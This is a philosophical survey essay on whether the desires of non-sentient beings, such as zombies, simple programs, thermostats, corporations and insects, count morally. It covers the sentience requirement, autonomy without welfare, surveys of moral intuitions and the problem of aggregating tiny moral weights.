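Andrew Lee replies by denying the third premise, because being able to have satisfied desires might not be enough to make something a welfare subject. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against the view that consciousness is the missing requirement. They imagine a zombie that is given a single unchanging experience of a completely white visual field. The zombie is now conscious, but it is very hard to believe that this makes its satisfied desires good for it when they weren't before.

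A defender of the sentience requirement can point out that seeing white doesn't feel good or bad. But we can give the zombie a faint, constant itch instead. It is then sentient, so the requirement implies that its wish to publish a book now counts, although the itch has nothing to do with the book. This is a serious problem for a requirement based only on whether the desire's holder can feel something.

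It doesn't follow that the zombie's wish counted all along. We could equally conclude that the wish doesn't count even with the itch, because the zombie still has no feelings about the book. So the case supports the view that feeling has to be part of the desire at least as much as it supports Bradford's conclusion.

### Phenumb

In *Sympathy and Subjectivity* (1999), Peter Carruthers argues that the frustration of a desire can deserve sympathy even when nobody feels it. His example is Phenumb, who has conscious desires but feels no pleasure or disappointment when they are satisfied or frustrated. Phenumb still believes that what he achieves was worth doing, and when he fails, he knows that he has lost something he valued. Carruthers thinks that Phenumb is clearly an appropriate object of moral concern, and that we can easily find out what matters to him by asking.

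He wanted this conclusion because he then held a theory of consciousness on which most animals probably have no conscious experiences, and in 1989 he had inferred from it that their pains don't warrant our sympathy. He meant Phenumb to show that this didn't follow. If thwarting Phenumb's desires harms him although he feels nothing, the harm must consist in the frustration of those desires, and a creature without conscious experiences could be harmed in the same way.

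The first part of the argument is quite convincing, but it doesn't undermine the sentience requirement. As Chalmers notes, Phenumb can feel pain, so he is sentient, and under the requirement all his desires already count, felt or not. His case is a problem for people who think only felt satisfactions and frustrations count.

Carruthers can extend his argument to beings that feel nothing at all only by assuming that Phenumb's other experiences add nothing to the importance of his projects. Perhaps they don't, just as the oppressed author's ability to enjoy his breakfast seemed to have nothing to do with his book. But Phenumb also consciously wants his projects to succeed. If we remove that conscious desire too, and if having a point of view requires consciousness, he no longer has a point of view that we could learn about by asking him. Chalmers's intuitions about unemotional goals also change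 at this step.

In 2004, Carruthers argued that there can be suffering without consciousness. By the time of *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), he had adopted a different theory of consciousness and concluded that there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals are conscious. But he also argued that this question has no ethical importance, so he still thought that harm doesn't have to be felt.

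Carruthers's conclusion about sympathy is also weaker than it may sound. He is a contractualist, meaning he takes moral rules to be those that rational agents would agree on, and he has long denied that animals have moral standing. On his view, it can make sense to sympathise with a creature without owing it anything. A desire theorist who wants to include non-sentient agents needs to show that we must take their desires into account, not just that sympathy for them is appropriate.

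### The comparison with speciesism

Peter Singer's argument against speciesism starts from the principle that equal interests matter equally. If pain makes a human and an octopus worse off by the same amount, their pains matter equally. Kagan replied in 2016 that Singer has a similar prejudice, since he counts only the interests of sentient beings. Lee asks in *Speciesism and Sentientism* (2022) whether Singer's argument works against people who favour conscious beings.

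Singer's principle is that if two interests affect their holders' welfare equally, they matter equally morally. A speciesist violates this principle by thinking that a human's interest matters more than an octopus's even when both affect welfare equally. Someone who thought that a conscious being's interest mattered more than a non-conscious being's equal interest would violate it in the same way.

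But Lee points out that when people say consciousness matters, they usually mean that it is what makes a being able to have interests. If that is right, non-conscious beings have no interests to discount. If the comparison is read as a claim about whatever interests such beings have, it would be trivially true that conscious beings' interests matter more than theirs, and also that they matter equally, because non-conscious beings have none.

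A critic of the consciousness requirement must first show that some non-conscious being has interests. Nearly everyone agrees that an octopus can be better or worse off, but whether a plant or a corporation can is controversial. Lee concludes only that this critic has more to prove than the critic of speciesism, not that interests require consciousness. A speciesist could similarly claim that only humans have interests, but they would then have to deny that anyone can harm a dog.

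Lee relies heavily on what people now agree about, which is weak evidence on a question like this. Some followers of Descartes, for example, wrongly denied that dogs feel pain. Still, Lee's argument is only about who has the burden of proof, and he seems right about that.

His defence is available only to desire theorists who say that satisfying a zombie's desires isn't good for the zombie. Those who say that it is good for the zombie but doesn't count morally are treating equal benefits unequally, which violates Singer's principle.

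Preference utilitarians would find it harder to justify ignoring the zombie, because they count preferences directly in deciding what is right, and their natural principle is that equally strong preferences count equally. If they accept the functional definition of desire, they already agree that the zombie has preferences, so ignoring those preferences looks much more like speciesism. They would have to explain why the zombie's preferences are not of the relevant kind.

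### Doubts about the importance of consciousness

Some philosophers doubt that consciousness deserves its central place in ethics. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that if materialism about the mind is true, consciousness is probably not particularly important morally. He argues that people come to think it is important through introspection. When you are in pain, introspection seems to reveal something obviously awful and nothing like activity in nerve cells. If materialism is true, introspection gives a badly mistaken impression of what pain is, so perhaps we shouldn't trust it about how much pain matters either.

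Illusionists deny that anything is conscious in the sense philosophers have in mind. They think the brain represents itself as having special inner experiences that it doesn't have. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out that if nothing is conscious in that sense and people have moral standing, then moral standing can't require that kind of consciousness.

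David Papineau denies that consciousness is either necessary or sufficient for moral standing. He is a materialist but not an illusionist, and he has long argued that the concept of consciousness is vague. It clearly applies to people, but there may be no fact about whether it applies to a creature built very differently. Jonathan Birch describes a similar problem in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (2022). On one popular form of materialism, "consciousness" might refer to a property of nerve cells that only mammals have, or to a much more widespread way of processing information, and nothing settles which. It would be strange if an octopus's moral standing depended on a choice between two meanings of a word.

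Leonard Dung replied to Kammerer in 2024 that materialism gives us no reason to expect introspection to be wrong about the value of experiences. For centuries people knew that water relieves thirst, even though they were wrong about what water is. Someone with a burnt hand may similarly be mistaken about the nature of pain and still be right that it is awful. This seems to be a good answer if pain is a physical process, because that process is then awful. The reply less clearly helps against illusionism, which holds that the awful feeling introspection describes doesn't exist.

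Even illusionism doesn't support counting the desires of every agent. What happens in a person with a burnt hand still differs greatly from what happens in a company that misses a sales target. An illusionist can say that the first sort of state matters and that a being's desires count only if it has such states. This requirement would closely resemble the sentience requirement but be stated in terms of what the states do. Kagan's robots would meet it if they worked just as people do, and it would then be a mistake to say that they lack something we have. If they worked differently, we would need to know which differences matter, and Kammerer's argument doesn't establish that.

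In *Consciousness ain't all that*, Levy (2024) thinks that many arguments for the moral importance of consciousness are circular and can't explain why some beings seem to matter more than others. He suggests that functional properties give beings moral standing, and that consciousness may be unnecessary and add relatively little.

A fairly simple answer to the second complaint is that consciousness could determine whether a being matters at all, while its other capacities determine how much. The first complaint is harder to dismiss, since Singer largely asserted the link between sentience and interests. But Levy's suggestion needs its own argument, because a corporation has many sophisticated functional properties.

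A compromise is to give the interests of non-conscious beings some weight, but less than those of conscious beings. This is compatible with Birch's claim in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* that when a being consciously experiences the frustration of its interests, those interests deserve higher priority than those of a non-conscious being that behaves similarly. The compromise fits many people's reactions to zombies better than ignoring them completely, but it doesn't explain why their interests should have any weight.

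### Respect without welfare

All these arguments try to show either that non-sentient agents have something at stake or that having a stake doesn't depend on feeling. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, suggests another way such agents might matter. He imagines Artemis, an alien or robot who never has an emotion or any other affect. She can step back from her impulses and act on her own judgement of what she ought to do. Her judgements are usually sensible, she knows enough about her situation, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. These conditions are enough to make her autonomous.

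Mogensen argues that nothing can be good or bad for Artemis, because what is good for someone has to resonate with them, and everything leaves her cold. Her own judgement that something would be good for her can't make up for this. To show why, he adapts an example about Stan, a lawyer who sincerely believes that life in a small town would be best for him, but who becomes glum and finds it hard to get out of bed every time he visits one. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about what is good for him.

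Even so, we may be able to wrong Artemis. Suppose your vegan housemate makes a lentil stew and you secretly add a little meat because you think she needs the protein. This is wrong even if the meat does her good, and even if she gave up meat for moral reasons and not for her own sake. You have failed to respect her right to run her own life. If respect for a person's choices isn't just a way of promoting their welfare, Mogensen sees no reason why we should owe it only to people who have welfare.

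His other argument is about killing. It seems about as wrong to kill an unhappy old person painlessly against their will as to kill a happy young one, although the young person loses much more. The victim's autonomy could explain both this and why it seems wrong to kill unemotional Vulcans.

The stew example shows that respect isn't always about welfare, but it doesn't show that a being without welfare is owed respect. The housemate is conscious and has a life that can go well or badly. Perhaps others are obliged to respect her choices only if both of these are true. Mogensen discusses a view of this kind, on which an agent's autonomy deserves respect only if the agent is conscious, and worries that it is a prejudice against the unconscious. He notes that Lee can reply to that charge by saying that unconscious beings have no interests to ignore. That reply works less well here, because on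 this view unconscious agents do have autonomy, and others can interfere with it.

Mogensen leaves open whether an agent has to be conscious to be autonomous, but he is attracted to an argument that it does. The argument starts from blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage see nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. Such a patient doesn't seem to have good reason to believe there is an object in front of them. If perception justifies beliefs only through conscious experience, a zombie has no justified beliefs about what it perceives, and so isn't rational enough to be autonomous. One could object that a patient who learnt that the guesses were nearly always right would have good reason to trust them. But the patient would presumably learn this by consciously seeing or hearing the results, which a zombie can't do.

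If autonomy doesn't require consciousness, corporations are a problem again. A company can have a code of ethics, gather evidence, discuss what it ought to do and change its plans as a result. Whether this is enough for autonomy is debatable, but it seems closer to what Artemis does than to what a thermostat does. Yet when a regulator breaks up a company against its board's wishes, few people would say the regulator has wronged the company itself.

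This view also gives little to Artemis. Mogensen explains that people who need money for food have a claim on our help that people who want money for their church do not, even if they would rather give to the church than eat. If Artemis has autonomy but no welfare, we may have to let her pursue her projects, but we have no duty of beneficence to help her succeed. Her desires limit what others may do to her, but satisfying them doesn't add to anyone's welfare, which is the subject of the desire-fulfilment theory.

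### Surveys of moral intuitions

Much of this debate depends on how people react to imaginary beings, which psychologists have studied. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner collected about 2,400 completed online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters, two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot. Their judgements about eighteen mental capacities fell into two groups. "Experience" included hunger, pain and joy, while "agency" included planning, memory and self-control.

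People also said which character they would find it more painful to harm. Their answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and only weakly with agency (0.26). The pattern was roughly reversed when they said who would deserve more punishment for causing a death. This appears to count against Kagan's view, since people seem to treat agency as a reason to hold someone responsible rather than to protect them.

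The result is less clear than it looks, because the survey covered only thirteen characters and asked about the respondents' own discomfort. Desire also fell into the experience group, meaning that people who credited a character with desires tended to credit it with feelings too, so the survey doesn't show what they would think of a being with desires but no feelings.

In a series of experiments reported in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing* (2012), Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that two factors independently affected people's judgements of a creature's moral standing: whether it could feel pleasure and pain, and how complex its thinking and way of life were. They suggested that philosophers disagree about moral standing partly because different traditions have emphasised different factors in ordinary people's judgements.

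*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ali Ladak, Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis, 2024) reports a more recent experiment, in which 1,163 people judged how wrong it would be to harm AI systems with different combinations of eleven features. Every feature made harming the system seem more wrong. The largest effects came from having a human-like body and from social traits that included expressing emotions, recognising them and cooperating.

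These studies don't show which beings have moral standing, because a majority can be wrong about that. They are more useful for explaining our reactions, and Kagan and Mogensen disagree about that explanation. The last study gives Mogensen some support, since people seem to feel more concern for a robot that expresses emotion. But it also gives us a reason to distrust our reaction to the robot mother and child, because a human-like body had one of the largest effects, and hardly anyone believes that a being matters because it is shaped like a human.

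## Where to draw the line for simple systems

In an online forum discussion, one participant objected to desire-based theories with the example of a short computer program that prints as many different prime numbers as it can and avoids printing any other number. The program has no face, voice or body, so it attracts none of the sympathy that people feel for a humanlike robot. On the functional definition of desire, it can be said to want to print primes, but the participant saw nothing bad about switching it off or making it print other numbers. If its desires count, it might be wrong to delete a computer virus that worked the same way and had copied itself trillions of times across the internet. We might even have to fill the universe with such programs, because their desires are so easy to satisfy.

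A desire theorist could deny that the program has desires by thickening the conditions on belief, but a somewhat longer program would then raise the same problem. It is better to look at what the objection assumes. Making the program print 9 frustrates its desire to avoid non-primes, if it has one. Switching it off is different, because a program that isn't running isn't disposed to do anything, so there may be no desire left to frustrate. (Someone who thinks that the dead grandfather's wish still counts can't say this.)

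The theorist can also deny that we should fill the universe with prime printers. A comment under *Humans are utility monsters*, a forum post about the moral weight of small creatures, describes Peter Singer's idea that preferences are like debts. It is good to pay the debts you have, but there is nothing good about taking on new ones just to pay them. Singer rejected the idea because it would make voluntary human extinction a good outcome. The debt view also doesn't help with the virus, because the virus's copies already exist.

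A theorist therefore needs to decide whether to exclude simple systems, count them fully or count them by degree. Paul Taylor defended counting all living things fully, holding that all organisms, including humans, have equal inherent worth. The same policy would be very hard to live by for programs, because they can be copied. A trillion copies would outnumber humanity by more than a hundred to one. Anyone who wanted to turn a town's park into a car park could outweigh the town's wishes by writing a program with the same desire and copying it.

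### What tiny weights add up to

Letting systems count to different degrees looks more sensible. Tomasik might give a thermostat's preference an extremely tiny weight, and he thinks it is probably better to thwart ten million thermostats than to let one mouse shiver for thirty seconds. But a larger number of thermostats could still outweigh the mouse.

Some invented numbers show why that matters. Let everything at stake for one person have a weight of 1, let everything at stake for each of $N$ devices have a weight of $w$, and suppose that weights simply add. If $w$ is one millionth and there are a billion devices, their total weight is

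$$Nw = 10^9 \times 10^{-6} = 1000.$$

The devices count morally as much as a thousand people, so we should save all of them rather than 999 people. On the same assumptions, a trillion prime printers count as much as a million people. Choosing a smaller $w$ only raises the number of devices needed to outweigh the same number of people.

A sharp threshold solves this problem for everything below it. Suppose we score systems for complexity, ignore any that score under 10, and give each of the rest one millionth of a person's weight. Devices that score 9 then count for nothing, however many there are. But if a software update raised the score of a billion of them to 10, together they would count as much as a thousand people.

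Another way to keep the total down is to make each system's weight fall faster than the number of systems grows. The following table also uses invented numbers. Each step down in complexity multiplies the number of systems by a thousand, and the two policies differ in how quickly they reduce the weight.

| Kind of system | Number | Total if weight falls 100-fold per step | Total if weight falls 10,000-fold per step |
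|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| One step simpler | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 100 million |
| Two steps simpler | 1 quadrillion | 100 billion | 10 million |
| Three steps simpler | 1 quintillion | 1 trillion | 1 million |

Under the first policy, the simplest systems have the most total weight, and adding another step makes this worse. Under the second, all the simpler systems together have about a ninth as much weight as the people, however many steps we add.

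Tomasik relies on something like the second policy when he considers whether physical processes even smaller than thermostats might dominate the total. He replies that a digital thermostat, with its small computer, display and buttons, is far more complex than a bond between two atoms, and that this complexity plausibly adds weight. That may be so, but the reply works only if weight falls faster than numbers rise as systems get simpler, and nothing about complexity guarantees that. The policy would also have to change with the numbers. If there were a thousand times as many of the simplest systems in the table, together they would weigh as much as all the people even under the steeper policy. We would then have to revise the policy, but it is hard to believe that how much a bacterium matters depends on how many other bacteria there are.

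One might instead say that thermostats probably don't matter at all, but that there is a one-in-a-million chance that each matters as much as a person. The expected weight of a billion thermostats is again that of a thousand people. But thermostats of the same model are alike, so presumably either all of them matter or none do. Saving the people would almost certainly be right, with a tiny chance of a loss equal to a billion people, a million times the expected loss. Someone who maximises expected value will treat this like the case of small weights, but someone who thinks it reasonable to disregard very remote chances can save the people. That isn't an option if thermostats definitely have a small weight, because then the loss is certain. Evidence can also lower the probability that thermostats matter, whereas if they really do have a small weight, learning more about them won't remove it.

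### Insects and microbes

The dispute over numerous beings with small weights now extends to real animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong combine two claims, neither of which they consider unreasonable. The moral claim is that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain. The scientific claim is that many insects have at least a millionth of an average human's capacity. There are about $10^{19}$ insects, so if the scientific claim held for all of them, they would together matter at least as much as ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the number alive.

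Their review discusses three recent books that approach radical conclusions like this one and then retreat from them. Webb Keane's *Animals, Robots, Gods* is mainly about how different cultures treat animals, gods and machines, while the other two propose principles for deciding which beings deserve moral concern. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch argues that when there is a realistic possibility that an animal is sentient, we should take precautions in proportion to the risk. He includes all adult insects but considers the case for plants and bacteria too speculative. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that no such panel would vote to raze London, although the city kills huge numbers of insects every year. If insects had a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience, a panel that represented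 each species in proportion to its numbers and likely sentience would have about a hundred representatives for insects for every one for humans.

Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* goes further. Sebo takes seriously the view that all beings that matter have an equal stake in life, so that the best possible ant life has no less weight than the best possible elephant life. As the reviewers observe, if we also treat equal interests equally across species, we should steer a runaway trolley towards a human stranger to save two ants. If we extend this to microbes, taking antibiotics looks monstrous. Sebo doesn't draw these conclusions. He says it is permissible in many cases to neglect the microbes in his body, and he gives practical reasons for people to look after themselves and those near them first. In an earlier article he considered "Pascal's bugging", in which a very low chance that microbes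 are sentient, multiplied by their enormous number, might require us to put them first. One of his answers was that if humans survive long enough to settle the galaxy, they could create many more microbes than would otherwise exist.

That is a strange reason not to sacrifice humanity to microbes, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are right to ask whether such practical considerations can carry so much weight. They don't say whether we should accept the principles and give human interests much lower priority, or treat the result as absurd and reject at least one principle.

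Desire theorists can't solve the problem of numbers just by requiring sentience. That requirement excludes thermostats and prime printers, but it admits insects if they are sentient, and insects vastly outnumber people. *Humans are utility monsters* puts the problem another way. A utility monster is an imagined creature that gets so much more out of everything than anyone else that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. Many people find that repugnant, but they would happily sacrifice any number of nematode worms to save one person. The post suggests that people are utility monsters to the worms. This is a fair challenge, but only to someone who thinks worms have interests, so we need to know whether there is a good reason to think simple systems have none.

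### Borrowed purposes

The reader of Fyfe's blog who said that a thermostat's desire derives from whoever turned the dial also argued more broadly that tools have no function for themselves, so they have no ends of their own. On this view, turning off a prime printer harms it no more than putting down a hammer harms the hammer.

John Basl examines this objection in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*. He notes that a maple tree's parts work towards its survival and reproduction. If that gives the tree interests, which he calls teleo interests, then sunlight serves them and acid sets them back, even though the tree feels nothing. Machines also have parts that work towards ends, but many environmental philosophers think machines have no interests, because a machine's ends derive from ours.

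Basl thinks this could mean two things, neither of which makes a moral difference. It could mean that machines exist only because people have a use for them. But the same is true of a field of corn, and a drought would be bad for the corn even if the farmer had abandoned the field. Or it could mean that we can't explain why a machine has its ends without mentioning someone's intentions. But a parent's intentions may explain why a child chose a certain career, and a promotion still benefits the child. Human intentions also help explain why dogs are the way they are. Basl concludes that if non-sentient organisms have interests of this kind, machines do too.

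The example of the child assumes that the child already has interests, so it can't show that the machine has any. But it does show that a goal can come from someone else and still be one's own, which is enough to answer the objection. The objection seems even weaker in the case of the virus. If its author has died and nobody else wants the primes, the copies keep printing them anyway, and it makes little sense to say that the goal belongs to a person who no longer exists.

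The objection still has some force against the thermostat, whose target changes whenever its owner turns the dial. Perhaps a thing has a goal of its own only if it would resist or work around an attempt to change the goal. But a programmer could make the prime printer meet that condition by adding a line that restores its original instructions whenever someone edits them, and most people would not see that as a reason to respect the program's goal.

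### Having a stake in the outcome

A better reason for exempting simple systems is that nothing is good or bad for them. A bread knife is a better knife when it is sharp, but sharpness isn't good *for* the knife. L. W. Sumner raised a similar challenge, discussed by Antoine Dussault, to the view that organisms that aren't sentient have a good of their own. Sumner argued that accounts of what is good for such an organism more plausibly describe its perfection, meaning how good an example of its kind it is, than its welfare. If Sumner is right, a flourishing oak and a working thermostat can both be excellent examples of their kinds without being well off.

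In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) describes an experiment in which evening primroses made sweeter nectar within three minutes of exposure to a recording of a flying bee or a similar artificial sound. The flowers vibrated in response to the sound, so they may work as ears. The sweeter nectar probably benefits the plant by improving its chance of cross-pollination. Godfrey-Smith thinks the plant is seeking its own good, and that this good doesn't derive from an observer's perspective. He expects this kind of agency to be more widespread in nature than sentience, since plants and single cells have no nervous systems.

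Nicholas Agar builds a moral theory on such goals. Agar (2001) argues that every living thing, from viruses that infect bacteria to elephant fish, is valuable in its own right, though organisms form a hierarchy. Morito (2003) explains in *Intrinsic Value* that Agar starts from the common assumption that people are valuable because of their psychology and uses science to show that other species share the relevant features. The simplest of these features are what *Life's Intrinsic Value* calls biopreferences, which are goals that get their content from biological function. A bacterium can therefore prefer sugar without having any thoughts about it.

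Agar's theory would give a desire theorist a reason to count bacteria and exclude thermostats, because evolution gave bacteria their goals and engineers gave thermostats theirs. But it is hard to see why this difference should matter. Basl thinks that a designer's intentions explain what a part is for at least as well as natural selection does. Some biologists also hold that selection favours genes, not organisms, so a bacterium's goals might be borrowed too, serving its genes rather than the bacterium itself. Agar treats this as a threat in his book. Morito complains that strategies like Agar's treat other living things as analogues of human beings, which seems a fair worry about bacteria. Selection shaped their behaviour towards an end, as it did ours, but that is probably not why we care about human preferences.

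#### Desires built from simpler desires

*Desire homuncularism* offers a way to separate living things from thermostats without relying on their history. It develops Daniel Dennett's 2017 suggestion, which drew on work by Terrence Deacon, that genuine minds are made of parts that themselves care in simpler ways. At the lowest level, two physical processes that would each soon run down alone can hold each other in check, so that both last longer. From such beginnings, the argument goes, systems arise that keep themselves going through the active work of their parts. These systems have something at stake in what happens to them, unlike a thermostat or AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo has a complex model of the game but a very simple goal.

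The paper illustrates the difference with a corporation and a volunteer club. A typical corporation still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but a club's aims shift when it gains or loses a member, because they come from what the members care about. It is also harder to fake the satisfaction of the club's aims. Changing the numbers in a spreadsheet could, in a sense, satisfy the corporation's goal, whereas fooling the club would require fooling each member about something different.

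This view helps explain why a prime printer seems not to care. Its only goal is in a few lines of code, and nothing else about it depends on whether it succeeds. The view is also fair to machines, because a non-biological system could have the right structure. However, having many parts with goals doesn't seem to be enough. A thousand small programs, each programmed to favour a range of numbers, could vote on what to print next. Adding or removing one would change what the group aims at, as in the club, but the group would be no easier to care about than a single prime printer. A defender can exclude the programs because they don't maintain themselves, but then the view depends mostly on self-maintenance, not on having parts with goals.

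The theory also makes the problem of numbers worse if caring matters wherever it occurs. The cells of a human body maintain themselves, so presumably they have a simple form of caring. A tumour the size of a grape may contain a billion cells. If each cell counted for one millionth as much as a person, cutting out the tumour would be as bad as killing a thousand people. A defender of the theory can answer that the simple caring of cells is an ingredient of desires that matter but doesn't matter by itself. That is a sensible answer, but it means that something besides simple caring determines which systems count.

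### Real interests that never win

Basl grants for the sake of argument that machines have teleo interests, but argues that we can ignore them in practice. People mostly use machines for what they were made to do, so these interests rarely conflict with ours. When they do, he thinks the interests of beings with attitudes always come first.

Basl begins with a conflict within one person. A man's reproductive system has the function of producing children, but if he doesn't want any, it is permissible for him to have a vasectomy. Someone might reply that only a few biological interests are sacrificed here, so Basl adds a case with larger numbers. In it, biologists can learn something important about the origins of plant life by growing a million trees and then destroying them, with no side effects. Basl thinks this would be permissible, even though the only immediate gain is satisfying our curiosity.

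If Basl is right that such interests always lose to ours, we don't need to add up their tiny weights. But the example of the trees shows only that a tree's interest weighs less than a millionth as much as the biologists' curiosity, so a billion trees might still outweigh that curiosity. To show that no number of trees could, we would need a reason to think that such interests don't add up against ours at all. Basl concedes that someone who objects to destroying the trees could accuse him of begging the question, and that any other thought experiment would beg it too. In a later book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, he rejects outright the view that all living things have moral value in their own right.

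A desire theorist also finds it harder to rank the interests this way. Basl can say that the tree's interest and the biologists' curiosity differ in kind, because only the biologists have attitudes. Someone who counts functional desires puts the biologists' curiosity and the prime printer's goal in the same category, so they need to explain why the curiosity should always outweigh the goal. They can't just say that the printer's desire is weaker, since the printer does nothing but pursue that goal.

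Basl also thinks that even if current machines do have attitudes, we have an excuse for ignoring them, because we have no idea whether a computer enjoys doing what its program tells it to do or hates it. This helps with the small probabilities discussed above. If we have no more reason to think that switching a machine off would harm it than that it would relieve it, the two possibilities cancel out, however many machines there are. But the argument depends on complete ignorance. If we had even weak evidence of what a machine wanted, the expected effects would no longer cancel, and the number of machines would matter again.

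### Is every threshold arbitrary?

The case for a cut-off is strongest when the line separates things that have something at stake from things that don't. A thermostat has nothing at stake, so its weight is exactly zero, however many thermostats there are, and nobody can gain moral influence by copying a file. Sentience is the most plausible such line. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings* asks whether your relatives should make great sacrifices to keep your body alive after you have lost consciousness. Most people would say no, even though the body still fights infections and heals its wounds, and so has plenty of the goals that Agar would call biopreferences. This suggests that what makes life valuable to us is more than being alive.

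The example shows how little a body's goals matter to us when nobody has feelings about them. It doesn't show that sentience is required for desires to count, because a permanently unconscious person has lost their plans and wishes as well as their sentience.

The main objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Tomasik says animals and people can be seen as very complicated thermostats, which use sensors and take actions to keep themselves in balance. He allows that we could require a minimum of thought, feeling or memory, but otherwise he finds it natural to count the thermostat a little. Where people set the minimum is also suspicious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think it looks self-serving to say that humans are just above a threshold that gives them priority over every other animal, while denying that any future being could pass a higher threshold and have priority over humans.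 Peter Carruthers, quoted by Godfrey-Smith, once called it "a fixed point" for him that invertebrates make no direct claims on us, although he thought they have desires that can be frustrated. People who are less sure of this will want a reason for excluding invertebrates.

The objection conflates an arbitrary cutoff with an arbitrary criterion. Any exact voting age is somewhat arbitrary, since nobody matures on their eighteenth birthday, but it isn't arbitrary to base voting rights on maturity instead of height. Similarly, the exact point at which a nervous system becomes capable of suffering may be unclear or not exist, but the difference between suffering and not suffering is plainly relevant. Godfrey-Smith says that we discover the limits of sentience but *decide* on the boundaries of moral concern. That decision can be more or less reasonable, and we need to justify treating similar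 cases differently. He thinks that concern can reasonably stop with sentience but doesn't have to. He admits that his view is somewhat unsystematic, because it gives agency great weight in people and none in plants.

A cut-off also needn't involve a sudden jump if we weight desires by how sentient their holders are. In a discussion of Godfrey-Smith's lecture, Selim Berker pointed out that a being can be more or less worthy of consideration. Let $T$ be the point where sentience begins to appear. The desires of systems at or below $T$ get no weight, and above $T$ the weight rises gradually from zero, so a mistake about exactly where $T$ is matters little for any single being. The prime printer is well below $T$, and so is a thermostat, unless one accepts the speculative view that thermostats are conscious.

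Bacteria are probably below $T$ too, though the reasons for excluding them are less secure than for the program. But beings just above $T$ have very small positive weights, and if those weights add up, enough such beings will outweigh any given number of people. Making the weight jump at $T$ instead of rising gradually doesn't help, because it gives each of these beings *more* weight. Raising $T$ until it excluded every very numerous creature would be arbitrary, since an insect's capacity to suffer doesn't depend on how many other insects there are.
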